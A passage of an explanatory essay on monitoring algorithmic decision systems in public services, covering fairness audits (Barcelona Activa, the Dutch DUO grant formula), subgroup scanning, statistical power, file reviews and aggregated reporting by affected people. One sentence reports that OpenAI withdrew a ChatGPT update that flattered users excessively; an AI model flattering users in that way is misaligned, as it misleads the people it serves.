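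Lighthouse Reports also obtained the agency's own fairness procedure. A group passed the opening test unless its share among the selected cases was double or half its share in the random sample, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. The journalists calculated that a model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass. When they ran the 2017 data through the procedure, it required no change to the model. It is unclear whether the agency ever used the procedure, but it shows that technically competent monitoring can still never raise an alarm if the people who run the system also choose the threshold.

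Random checks subject people to an investigation without any reason to suspect them. The agency can limit this burden by leaving payments running and asking only for documents it needs. DWP sends a random sample of low-risk advances to the same staff who review the high-risk ones, and withholds the risk rating so that it cannot influence them. However, DWP's published comparisons between groups do not use this sample, though the sample would have helped to show whether fraud really was more common among requests from non-UK nationals.

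### A fair total with unfair parts

Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, finds candidates for employers on a commercial platform called TalentClue. An analyst at the agency turns each employer's vacancy into search terms and filters, the platform returns matching profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited this process from September 2017 to September 2022, using about 497,000 entries, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

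Overall, the process looked fair to men and women. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be chance. Disparities appeared only when the audit split the figures by pay and age. For vacancies paying between €15,000 and €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786. For vacancies below €15,000 there was no gap. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the ratio of women's shortlisting rate to men's was 0.77. A check on age alone would have missed this disparity, since that age group had the highest shortlisting rate.

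The audit found other problems only by comparing the agency's data with an outside source. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, according to official surveys, but the agency's data included none. Galdón-Clavell could not establish whether they had never registered, employers or analysts had filtered them out, or someone had removed them when preparing the dataset. A deployer cannot calculate a selection-rate ratio for a group with no entries, so it also has to check whether any groups that should be in the records are missing.

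The missing records limit what the audit can explain. Nobody stored the analysts' search terms or recorded whether they filtered by sex and age, which TalentClue allows. The agency also kept no record of the candidates whom a search left out, so the shortlisting ratios cannot show whether the search excluded more women. Gender was missing from 24% of entries, and the data lacked qualifications and experience, which might account for part of the disparities. The significance tests also treat the entries as independent even though one candidate can appear in many of them, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. DWP avoided this problem by picking one request at random from each claimant. The audit is good evidence that an overall figure can mislead, but much weaker evidence about who or what caused the disparities.

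The audit also shows why a single check is not enough. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall rate halved from about 18% to 9%, apparently because competition for vacancies grew. This explains part of the narrowing, since a gap between two rates tends to shrink when both fall. If there were equal numbers of men and women, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher rose from roughly 0.7 to nearly 0.9, a real improvement but a smaller one than the fall in percentage points suggests.

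The ratio and the difference between groups can move in opposite directions. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) proves that when an agency serves people strictly in order of rank, the ratio between groups can grow without limit as the service becomes scarcer. The same can happen with investigations if the benefits agency loses staff and flags only the 1,000 highest scores instead of 10,000. Far fewer people would suffer wrongful suspensions, but those who did might come almost entirely from one group. A monitoring report should give the ratio, the difference and the number of people affected.

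### Searching for groups nobody named

So far the analyst has had to choose which groups to compare. This has the same weakness as impact assessment, because people tend to choose the groups they already worry about. Checking each characteristic separately can also miss differences between combinations of characteristics. Suppose the software flags 15% of young women and of older men, but 5% of young men and of older women, and the four groups are equally large. Comparing people by sex alone or age alone would show no difference, because the software flags 10% of women, of men, of the young and of the old.

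One solution is to scan combinations of characteristics. The analyst picks a measure, such as the flag rate or the share of flagged claims that were valid, and a program calculates it for every combination of the characteristics in the log. The program compares each group with everyone else and ranks the groups by how unlikely the difference would be by chance alone. Zhe Zhang and Daniel Neill, and later Michael Kearns and co-authors, developed early methods for this type of search. The number of groups grows quickly as characteristics are added. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 59,048 groups, because the definition of a group can require, exclude or ignore each one.

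A scan can find a group that nobody thought of, but only if the log contains the facts that define the group. At the benefits agency, a scan would put claimants with two jobs near the top of the list, and might single out those with two employers who pay every four weeks, which would almost reveal the cause. For this to work, the log would have to contain the number of jobs and the pay interval.

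Clustering sorts cases into groups of similar cases and then compares how the system treats each group. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) adapts a clustering method from earlier work on recommendation systems. All cases start in one cluster. The program picks the cluster whose members receive the most varied treatment, splits it in two by their characteristics, and keeps the split if it isolates a group that fares at least as badly as the original cluster. It repeats this until any further split would create clusters below a minimum size.

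Both methods look for large differences, so they will always find some, even in random data. The analyst must therefore confirm each finding on cases that the program did not use in its search. Holstege and colleagues set aside 20% of their data for this. Clustering is particularly attractive to deployers who hold no data on ethnicity or religion, which EU data protection law restricts. It can show that the system treats some cluster badly, but people must then work out who is in it.

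### The Dutch student grants

The tool's first large test was on a system that had already caused a scandal. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, paid a higher grant to students who lived away from their parents, and some students claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a formula to decide whom to investigate. It gave each student points for age and distance from their parents, then multiplied them by a factor for type of education. An 18-year-old on a basic vocational course who lived within a kilometre of their parents scored 1.2 × 100 = 120, twice the 60 points that counted as high risk. A 22-year-old university student who lived more than 50 kilometres away scored 0.8 × 15 = 12. Staff then chose from the list whom to visit at home.

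The formula did not refer to students' origin, and DUO did not record it. The bias came to light in June 2023 through journalists who asked lawyers about their clients. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023), they approached 70 lawyers, of whom 32 responded. Those 32 had defended students in 376 court cases, 367 of which involved a student with a migrant background. A survey of lawyers could not show how DUO selected students, since migrant families might be more likely to go to court. But the figure was so extreme that the minister immediately stopped the use of the risk model, as he later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

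DUO itself had missed several chances to find the problem. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report DUO commissioned from the Dutch foundation, found no sign that DUO had ever examined whether some demographic groups were over-represented in the higher risk categories. In 2019, after the childcare benefits scandal, DUO did check whether the formula discriminated directly, and correctly concluded that it did not. It apparently never considered indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good reason.

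DUO had drawn random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017. Algorithm Audit later analysed them and found that distance from parents had some value in predicting misuse, but found no adequate support for using age or type of education. DUO had therefore held evidence for years that two of its three criteria lacked a sound statistical basis.

To measure the disparity, Statistics Netherlands matched DUO's records with its own data on students' origin. It returned only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten, so DUO never learned any individual's origin. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports that in 2014 the formula rated students with a non-European migration background as high-risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff selected them for a home visit 6.2 times as often, and they were 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found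 nothing wrong.

Most of the disparity therefore arose after the software had scored the students. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) also reports that, even among students the formula rated as low-risk, those with a non-European background were 1.8 times as likely to get a visit. Individual prejudice need not be the reason. For example, DUO instructed staff not to visit student residences and to look for students registered with relatives. An audit of the formula alone would have missed most of the disparity, so a log must record the score and the human action separately.

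The random samples were too small to show whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often. Less than 4% of students in each sample had misused it, about 25 cases altogether, which is too few to divide by origin. The cases DUO found through its normal procedure could not answer the question either. Algorithm Audit describes a "magnifying glass effect", in which DUO found more misuse in this group largely because it checked the group much more often.

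Holstege and colleagues, some of whom work at Algorithm Audit, then tested whether clustering could have revealed the bias without any data on origin. They searched the 2014 records of 214,599 students for clusters with an unusually high share of high-risk ratings. They could not use false flags because DUO knew the true situation of only the 3,179 students it had investigated. The program found three clusters, and the researchers afterwards used the totals from Statistics Netherlands to estimate how many students in each had a non-European background.

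| Cluster | Students | Rated high-risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The cluster with the worst treatment had the highest proportion of students from the group that suffered discrimination. This is a modest result, because the program had only the three characteristics that the formula used. It found that vocational students living near their parents often got high scores, which was clear from DUO's scoring table. The link to ethnicity came from Statistics Netherlands, and the researchers already knew what they would find. The clusters were also based only on the formula's ratings, so they could not reveal the larger disparity that staff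 introduced.

The tool might still have helped in 2014. An official who saw that half of one cluster was rated high-risk, against 3% of another, might have asked who these students were and requested the data on origin nine years earlier. We cannot know whether officials who had never asked about indirect discrimination would have reacted this way. More convincing evidence would come from using such a tool on a system whose faults nobody has found yet, and giving the tool many more characteristics than the system itself uses.

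The minister eventually accepted that DUO had discriminated indirectly, and the government set aside €61 million for compensation. According to the Dutch trade publication Computable, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had no objective justification for its criteria and had therefore acted unlawfully. After dropping the formula, DUO chose students for checks at random, which treats them alike and produces the unbiased sample it had lacked.

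Leaving a characteristic out of a model does not rule out disparities in its results. In August 2026 the IMA, which protects EU citizens' rights in Britain, closed an inquiry into possible nationality bias in DWP's advances model. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) reports that DWP had shown, partly through confidential material, that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". The IMA also took account of DWP's other safeguards. But DUO's formula did not contain ethnicity either, and the absence of nationality from the inputs does not explain why the British model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often.

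### When a group is small

Suppose a group makes up 2% of claimants and the software flags its members 1.5 times as often as the average claimant. Among the agency's 10,000 flags a year, about 300 will concern this group, compared with the 200 expected if its members were flagged at the average rate. Chance alone would rarely shift the count by more than about 30, so the disparity is clear. A town that uses the same software and produces 500 flags a year will see about 15 for the group when 10 are expected. Chance alone would produce 15 or more about 8% of the time, so the town's count is only weak evidence of a disparity.

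The problem gets worse when an analyst tests many groups. If the town compares 200 groups of this size and the software treats them all alike, about 16 will still show an excess as large as 15 against 10. The usual remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk at 5% with 200 groups, the analyst accepts a result only if chance would produce it less than 0.025% of the time. The number of flags needed to detect the disparity is then approximately

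$$n = \left(\frac{z_1\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_2\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

In this formula, $p_0$ is the group's expected share of flags (0.02) and $p_1$ is its actual share (0.03). The value of $z_1$ depends on how strict the test is, and is 3.48 here. The value of $z_2$ depends on the desired chance of detecting a real disparity, and is 0 for a 50% chance and 0.84 for an 80% chance.

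| Group's share of claimants | Groups tested | Flags for an even chance of detection | Flags for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| 2% | 59,048 | 4,500 | 6,600 |
| 0.2% | 200 | 24,000 | 41,000 |

The benefits agency produces the 2,400 flags needed for an even chance of detection in just under three months, and the 4,000 needed for a good chance in just under five. The town would need almost five years for an even chance and eight for a good one, by which time it would probably have replaced the software. Testing 300 times as many groups less than doubles the number of flags needed, but a group one-tenth the size needs ten times as many. Some of the people most exposed to harm, such as wheelchair users from one small migrant community, belong to groups so small that no single deployer will ever have enough flags.

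Large disparities are much easier to detect. People with two jobs submit 4% of claims but account for 12% of flags, three times the expected share. With about 200 flags, which the agency produces in about a week, it would have a better than 80% chance of detecting this disparity, even while testing 200 groups. If the agency takes months to notice the payroll fault, it is probably because nobody recorded the number of jobs or looked at the results.

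A small deployer with too little data can combine several years of it, though it will then react slowly. Twenty towns that use the same software can also pool their flags, and the provider is well placed to organise this. Repeating a test every month increases the chance of a false alarm, but some tests stay valid however often an analyst repeats them. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) applies such tests to reports from the public. A result that is not statistically significant can still justify reading some files. The town can read the 15 cases in a day or two, and if nine of them contain the same mistake, it needs no further statistics.

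### Wrongs done to everyone alike

The main objection to statistical monitoring is that comparing groups cannot reveal a wrong that affects all of them equally. Suppose no statute allows the benefits agency to suspend payment because of a flag. Every suspension is then unlawful, but the selection-rate ratios could all be 1. Group comparisons would also miss letters that give no reasons, and a debt calculation that is wrong for every claimant, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme. An agency could even improve its ratios by extending the unlawful treatment to groups it had spared. Monitoring detects discrimination better than it detects other rights violations, and a deployer that relies on group comparisons may come to think that discrimination is the only violation possible.

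Supporters can reply that the same records allow other measures, such as the reversal rate, which is the share of appeals that claimants win. Its overall level matters more than any difference between groups. According to Algorithm Audit, DUO officials upheld students' objections equally often whatever the students' origin, so a comparison between groups would have suggested no problem. But Erasmus Magazine reports that DUO lost one in four of the cases that went to court, and that its evidence sometimes consisted of asking neighbours whether they ever saw the student. When judges overturn a quarter of the decisions they examine, something is probably wrong with how the agency decides, even if it treats all groups alike.

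Reversal rates cover only people who appeal. The benefits agency's letters give no reasons, so a low number of appeals may be a result of the violation. Recorded outcomes also miss errors that people don't challenge. If an investigator wrongly concludes that a student lives at home and the student gives up, the log will show the flag as correct.

Reviewing a random sample of files for legality avoids both problems. A lawyer who did not work on the cases reads each file in full and asks whether a law authorised the suspension, whether the letter explained it, whether the claimant had a chance to respond, and whether the evidence supported the result. The review needs few files and no comparison between groups. If a defect affects 5% of cases, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected case, and a defect that affects every case will be in the first file. The review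 gives less assurance about rare defects. Even if the lawyer finds nothing wrong in 100 files, up to about 3% of all cases could still be defective.

Reading files can also reveal a kind of harm that nobody defined in advance. A program that compares flag rates would ignore an investigator's note that says "phoned employer to confirm hours", but a careful lawyer might ask what the employer learned from the call. If investigators don't write down their calls, the lawyer will not find out about them. The files will also not mention the eligible person who heard about the suspensions from a neighbour and decided not to claim.

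## The case for reports from the people affected

The main reason to collect reports from the people affected is that they know about harms missing from the agency's records. If an investigator's phone call revealed a claimant's disability benefit to her employer, she knows about the call even if nobody recorded it. An eligible person who decided not to claim after hearing about suspended payments knows the reason for that decision. A benefits agency's records describe what the agency did, but most of the harm happens elsewhere. A log can show that a payment stopped for ten days, but not that rent was due during that time.

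People can also report any problem, including one nobody thought to check for. An impact assessment covers only the risks its writers thought of, and a statistical comparison covers only the fields someone chose to record.

A single report proves little. A claimant with two jobs who loses her payment can't tell whether she was unlucky or whether the software treats everyone like her the same way. Discrimination in particular is a pattern across many decisions, and each victim usually sees only one of them. Many reports taken together can reveal such patterns.

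### Complaints, appeals and reporting systems

People who complain tell the deployer in their own words that something went wrong, while people who appeal ask someone with authority to change a decision. Appeals give stronger evidence of error because a tribunal examines the file and rules on it, but they are narrower and slower. The claimant may win her money back without the tribunal considering the call to her employer, and a ten-day suspension will end long before a tribunal could hear the case.

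A dedicated reporting system collects accounts of harm to find patterns, and the person who reports may not benefit. Medicine has used such systems for decades. In the United States, two federal health agencies run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Patients may report health problems that follow a vaccination, and manufacturers and health professionals must report some of them. A single report does not show that the vaccine caused the problem. Analysts look for problems that are reported unusually often and then investigate them.

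The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. Outside researchers have found worrying trends in the complaints database, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted. They blame the emphasis on resolving complaints one by one (*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, 2026). The benefits agency could make the same mistake. If its complaints team restores each payment within a week and closes the file, it will meet its monthly targets but may never notice that eleven of the complainants had two jobs.

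### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues call their alternative aggregated individual reporting and define it by three components. People affected by a particular system report specific experiences with it, someone combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and certain results lead the organisation in charge to act. An online form that nobody analyses or a chart that never leads to a decision would not qualify.

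The provider, the deployer or an outsider can run the reporting system. The benefits agency could look up the claim behind each report and fix the software's settings, but it could also define the scope narrowly or ignore the results. An ombudsman or a charity could put pressure on the agency, but would know little beyond what people reported and might run out of money. Dai and colleagues note that several projects of this type have disappeared. They know of no public system for AI in mainstream use that meets their definition, so the evidence comes from simulations, reanalysed data and neighbouring fields.

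How well a reporting system works depends heavily on its rules. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, draw on reporting in health and transport to list what designers must decide: which events count, what a report contains, who must report and who may, when reports are due, who sees the information, and what penalties or protections apply. They recommend compulsory reporting only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reporting for the rest, because broad or vague duties can overwhelm a system with poor reports. The benefits agency might require its investigators to report every suspension longer than 28 days, and let claimants, relatives and advisers report anything else.

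According to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the OECD's monitor has catalogued more than 17,000 AI incidents from international news, and the AI Incident Database holds over 1,600 reports from news, industry and academic sources. The AI Incident Database also takes submissions from the public and encourages people to send in doubtful cases. But an entry is typically a newsworthy event involving any AI system anywhere, so readers can count events by type but can't work out how one system treats different people. The counts are also hard to interpret, because a rise may mean that systems have become more harmful or only that more people use them (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026). A payroll fault at one benefits agency would probably never make the news, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) acknowledges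 that some incidents come to light only if the people affected report them.

A few projects show what combined reports can achieve. FairFare collects pay data from rideshare drivers, many of whom already suspected that the platforms underpaid them. Dai and colleagues report that the data helped drivers organise and influenced legislation. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, asked volunteers to report YouTube recommendations they regretted watching, and found that people in non-English-speaking countries fared worst. Both projects measured something their organisers had chosen in advance, so they are closer to surveys than to an open reporting system.

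### Comparing shares

In 2025 Dai and colleagues published a statistical test for finding groups that suffer disproportionate harm, using only reports and the make-up of the population. Reports alone can't show how often each group suffers harm, since most people affected may never report it. The test therefore compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the population. People with two jobs make 4% of claims at the benefits agency. If they suffered harm and reported it as often as everyone else, they would also make about 4% of the reports.

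Let $\mu_G^0$ be a group's share of the people subject to the system and $\mu_G$ its share of the reports. The analyst chooses a threshold $\beta$ and tests whether

$$\mu_G > \beta\,\mu_G^0$$

With a threshold of 2, people with two jobs would have to make more than 8% of the reports. The groups need not be demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest treating batches of a medicine as groups, and the agency could do the same with its local offices or successive versions of its software.

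A group can be over-represented because it suffers more harm or because it reports more readily. The two effects multiply:

$$\frac{\mu_G}{\mu_G^0} = RR_G \times \frac{\rho_G}{\rho}$$

Here $RR_G$ is the relative risk, the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. The number of reports from the group, including mistaken ones, per case of harm in the group is $\rho_G$, and $\rho$ is the same ratio for the whole population. Nobody knows $\rho_G/\rho$ exactly, but an analyst may be able to justify an upper limit, $b$, in which case the group's relative risk is at least $\beta/b$.

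If no group's ratio of reports to harm exceeds the average by more than 25%, a group with 1.75 times its expected share of reports has at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average risk of harm. People with two jobs, whose expected share is 4%, would reach 1.75 times that share if they made 7% of the reports. The conclusion depends on the 25% limit, which the analyst has to assume or estimate from other data.

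### Checking after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, and anyone who wants to stop a harm early will check them often. With an ordinary significance test, each extra check raises the risk of a false alarm.

The test that Dai and colleagues favour works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with €1 and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from a particular group. The odds are fair if the group's true share of reports equals the threshold, and worse than fair if the share is lower. In either case, the gambler's chance of ever reaching €20 is at most one in 20, so if the gambler does reach €20, the group is probably over-represented. Because this limit holds however long the betting continues, the analyst can check the result after every report and stop at any time without raising the risk of a false alarm.

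The computer keeps the logarithm of the gambler's money as a score, which starts at zero and changes with each report:

$$\omega_t = \omega_{t-1} + \ln\bigl(1 + \lambda_t\,(x_t - \beta\mu_G^0)\bigr)$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if report number $t$ comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't. The program sets the size of the bet, $\lambda_t$, between 0 and 1 using only earlier reports, and bets more when the group has appeared often in them. With $k$ groups and an acceptable overall false-alarm risk $\alpha$, it raises an alarm when any group's score reaches $\ln(k/\alpha)$, which again applies the Bonferroni correction.

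For people with two jobs and a threshold of 2, $\beta\mu_G^0$ is 0.08. At the largest bet, each report from this group multiplies the money by 1.92, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.92. If the agency tests 200 groups and accepts a 5% risk overall, the money has to grow 4,000-fold to raise the alarm. The software wrongly flags 5,480 claims a year, 1,080 of them from people with two jobs, so this group would make about a fifth of the reports if everyone were equally likely to report. The alarm would then come after roughly 130 reports, or somewhat more in practice because the program takes time to find the right bet. Testing 2,000 groups instead of 200 would add only about 36 reports.

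If one in ten wrongly flagged claimants reports, 130 reports take almost three months to arrive. An agency with a good log could find the same disparity there in about a week, so it hardly needs this test to find the payroll fault. The test is more useful to an ombudsman or a network of advice centres that cannot see the log but has reports and figures on who claims.

### Myocarditis after vaccination

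Dai and colleagues first tried the method on a harm that is now well known. Some Covid-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. The researchers replayed the VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after a Covid-19 vaccination in the order they arrived. They divided people by sex and age into 29 groups and estimated each group's share of the vaccinated population from official figures. They set the threshold at 2, assuming that no group sends mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate.

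The researchers compared the betting test with two versions of a simpler method, the Z-test, which counts a group's reports and raises an alarm when the count exceeds the threshold by more than a margin for chance. The strict version uses a margin wide enough to be reliable for any number of reports. The approximate version uses a narrower margin that is reliable only with many reports, so they applied it only once there were at least 25.

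| Test | Reports before it flagged men aged 18–29 | Reports before it flagged boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Z-test | 34 (22 February 2021) | 256 (10 May) |
| Betting test | 61 (23 March) | 241 (8 May) |
| Strict Z-test | 69 (28 March) | 530 (30 May) |

All three tests flagged young men first. At the time, doctors had published individual cases, but the studies that identified young men as the worst-affected group came later. The tests flagged boys later, partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. The results did not depend heavily on the order in which reports arrived. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the betting test flagged a group within the first 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles.

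This is good evidence that a few dozen reports can reveal who is at risk. Still, vaccines are a favourable case because patients know they have had one, a doctor diagnoses the condition, and professionals have a duty to report it. None of this is true for a person whose benefit claim was scored by a computer. Publicity may also have helped, since doctors who have read about myocarditis in young men are more likely to look for it and report it.

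### Simulated complaints about mortgages

The second experiment is closer to automated decisions. Journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities in US mortgage approvals in 2019, even among applicants in similar financial positions. Dai and colleagues used the same public data for three large lenders, covering about 183,000 refused applicants. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and formed 115 groups by combining race, sex and age.

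No applicants had reported anything, so the researchers simulated three patterns of reporting. In the first, 90% of the refused applicants with healthy finances reported, but only 10% of those in the worst financial position did. In the second, every refused applicant reported. The third reversed the first, so that people with weak finances, whose refusals were easier to justify, reported most. The researchers ran each version 100 times, and the betting test gave these averages.

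| Who reports most | Threshold | Reports before the first alarm | True relative risk of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 1.2 | 638 | 1.70 |
| All refused applicants equally | 1.2 | 519 | 1.65 |
| Applicants with weak finances | 1.2 | 403 | 1.65 |
| Applicants with healthy finances | 1.8 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants equally | 1.8 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
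| Applicants with weak finances | 1.8 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

Even when most reports came from people whose refusals were probably justified, the test usually identified a group that had suffered more unjustified refusals. But it needed hundreds of reports, compared with dozens for the vaccine data, and raising the threshold from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number required by 11 to 26. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low threshold and raising it, which is mathematically valid without collecting new data.

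At a threshold of 1.2, the strict Z-test needed about three times as many reports as the betting test. The approximate Z-test was much faster, but with a threshold of 1.6 and reports mainly from people with weak finances, it wrongly flagged groups whose true risk was on average only 5% above normal.

The simulation also shows how much the assumption about reporting matters. When all refused applicants reported, one group made 2.3 times as many reports per unjustified refusal as the average. In the most favourable version, the highest figure was still 1.4, so an analyst who assumed a limit of 1.25 would have been wrong about at least one group in every version. The limit held for most groups in the favourable version, which makes the calculation a reasonable guide to where to look, but a flagged group needs checking against actual files before anyone quotes its relative risk.

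### Finding a kind of harm that nobody named

In both experiments, the researchers had already named the harm. They searched VAERS for "myocarditis" in one and decided what counted as an unjustified refusal in the other. The test can find unexpected victims, but someone else has to discover the kind of harm first. For the vaccine, doctors who published individual cases had discovered it.

Free text offers a way around this. A program converts each report into a long list of numbers, so that reports with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups the reports whose numbers are close. A person or a language model reads each group and names it. At the benefits agency, "my manager asked about my illness" and "how did work find out I get this benefit?" share hardly any words, but a good program would group them together. The agency could then discover disclosures to employers even though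 its complaint form has no box for them.

Real data of this type come from a hospital system in the United States whose doctors use AI scribes, which listen to appointments and draft the medical notes. The doctors can send comments on each draft. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) grouped 467 of these comments without fixed categories. Among the comments about safety, the largest group, with 72 comments, concerned medication, including wrong doses and poor instructions for reducing a dose gradually. The study could not measure how common these errors are, but a hospital can respond by telling doctors to check the medication section of every draft.

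Grouping can be combined with the betting idea to detect when a topic grows. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied 137,154 posts from an online forum about the chatbot. A program learned 64 themes from the posts and relearned them whenever they no longer described new posts well, which happened three times in about two and a half years. A test that stays valid under repeated checks looked for growth of more than 5% in any theme of interest. When run on the past posts in order, the test would have raised an alarm about people using ChatGPT for therapy by 29 October 2024. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that flattered users excessively, after complaints spread online.

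The researchers chose the therapy theme in hindsight, and someone watching 64 themes in 2024 might have picked others. The version of the theme learned in the forum's first months never produced an alarm, because it described later posts too poorly. So the method narrows down what people have to read, but someone still has to recognise that a theme matters.

The broadest attempt so far is by Rowe and colleagues, who used a language model to pick out 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI and sort them into categories built from the posts themselves. These categories at least partly covered 21 of the 24 in an established expert list. They also included some that the list lacked, such as unfair pay algorithms in gig work, which people wrote about more than anything else within the broad category of bias and discrimination. The method is noisy. In a check of 100 posts, about 30% of those the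 model had classed as describing harm did not, and 45% of all the posts involved general frustration with a product. A deployer's own complaints would contain less irrelevant material, but probably too few cases of rare harms to form a group, so someone would still have to read the letters if, for example, only three claimants wrote about their employers.

### People who do not know

One objection is that people cannot report a system they have never heard of. New York City is an example. Its Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish information about it and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023 and relied largely on complaints. By June 2025 it had received two complaints, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide that summarises an audit by the New York State Comptroller.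 When the auditors made 12 test calls to complain, only three reached the right department.

The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the city had found one, so the lack of complaints did not mean that employers were complying. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the city handled complaints. People can use the complaints page of the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* to report employers who used a tool without the required audit. To do so, a rejected applicant would have to know that a tool had rejected her and that nobody had audited it.

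Supporters can reply that this is bad design. A claimant doesn't need to know about the software to report that her payment stopped, and the agency can use the claim number to match her report to the system. Every suspension letter could carry a link for reporting what happened. This works well where the decision is visible, but much less well in hiring, where an applicant sees only a rejection email and doesn't know how others fared. The AI Act gives some people rights to complain and to receive an explanation, but someone who doesn't suspect anything will rarely use them.

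### People who do not report

Besides awareness, reporting takes time, confidence and often a good command of the language, and the people a system harms most may have the least of these. Some also fear that a complaint will draw attention to their claim. If a group faces twice the average risk of harm but makes half as many reports per harm, the two effects cancel out in the formula for over-representation. The group's share of reports then equals its share of the population, so the test does not detect the higher risk.

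The test can still detect large disparities when the affected group under-reports somewhat. People with two jobs are wrongly flagged at 4.9 times the average rate, so they would still exceed a threshold of 2 if they reported half as readily as others. They would fall just short if they reported 35% as readily, and having little time to wait on hold could make them less likely to report. The test's assumption only guards against groups that report too much, so an alarm is evidence of a disparity, but the lack of one isn't evidence that there is no disparity.

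People also often report nothing. In the scribe study, 415 of the 470 doctors sent no written comments, although they were well educated and could comment inside the program. Dai and colleagues point out that a doctor may correct an error without reporting it.

A deployer can measure under-reporting. The benefits agency could phone 300 randomly chosen claimants whose payments it had suspended, ask what happened to them, and check how many had reported it. If 20% of claimants in their fifties had reported it but only 4% of those who needed an interpreter, each report from the second group should count for about five from the first. These weights would be rough if the samples were small. The agency would also hear from people who would never have written in. To reach people who never claimed, it would have to accept reports through advice centres, food banks and doctors' surgeries, where those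 people go for other reasons.

### Organised and mistaken reports

Some reports will be wrong. A claimant may blame the software for a delay at the bank, or may have misreported her income and resent being caught. Other reports will come from campaigns, as when online reviewers flood a product with bad ratings for reasons unrelated to its quality.

A single person who reports often can also skew the results. One group of 67 comments about AI scribes concerned sleep medicine, and it appears to exist largely because one sleep specialist sent so many. The comments show that the scribe made mistakes in sleep medicine, but they give no reason to think it did worse there than elsewhere. The researchers tried a simple correction for heavy reporters, but it did not help.

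Counting people instead of reports removes part of the problem, and a deployer can also check a random sample of reports against the files. A campaign is harder to handle statistically, because the betting test assumes that reports arrive independently. If an advice centre urges all its clients with two jobs to report in the same week, the score will jump whatever their true risk. But organised reports are often true. The eleven clients who reached the benefits agency through an advice centre had a real grievance, and would probably not have complained on their own. The sensible response to a sudden cluster is to read the cases, because an agency that discards reports for being organised will lose its best source on people who don't complain alone.

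### The work of reporting

Reporting also shifts work from the organisation that caused the harm to the people who suffered it. A claimant who has lost her income must describe the loss on a form, perhaps repeatedly, and the main beneficiaries will be other claimants who keep their payments as a result. If reporting becomes the main safeguard, an agency can launch a poorly tested system and rely on claimants' unpaid work to find its faults.

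Dai and colleagues see their proposal as a supplement to other forms of evaluation. They also argue that people who live under a consequential system deserve a say in whether it continues, as citizens do with a government. That argument supports letting people report problems, but it doesn't justify making their protection depend on reporting. Having a say also achieves little if nobody listens, as people who complained about automated debt decisions in the Netherlands and Australia discovered.

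A deployer can considerably reduce the burden of reporting. The benefits agency already receives appeals, phone calls and letters, and could analyse those before asking anyone to fill in another form. It could let a claimant report by voice in her own language, take the dates and amounts from its own records, and tell her what it did with the information. Repayment should not depend on reporting either. In the payroll case, a few dozen people with two jobs might report, but the agency would owe money to about a thousand.

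## The case for independent investigation

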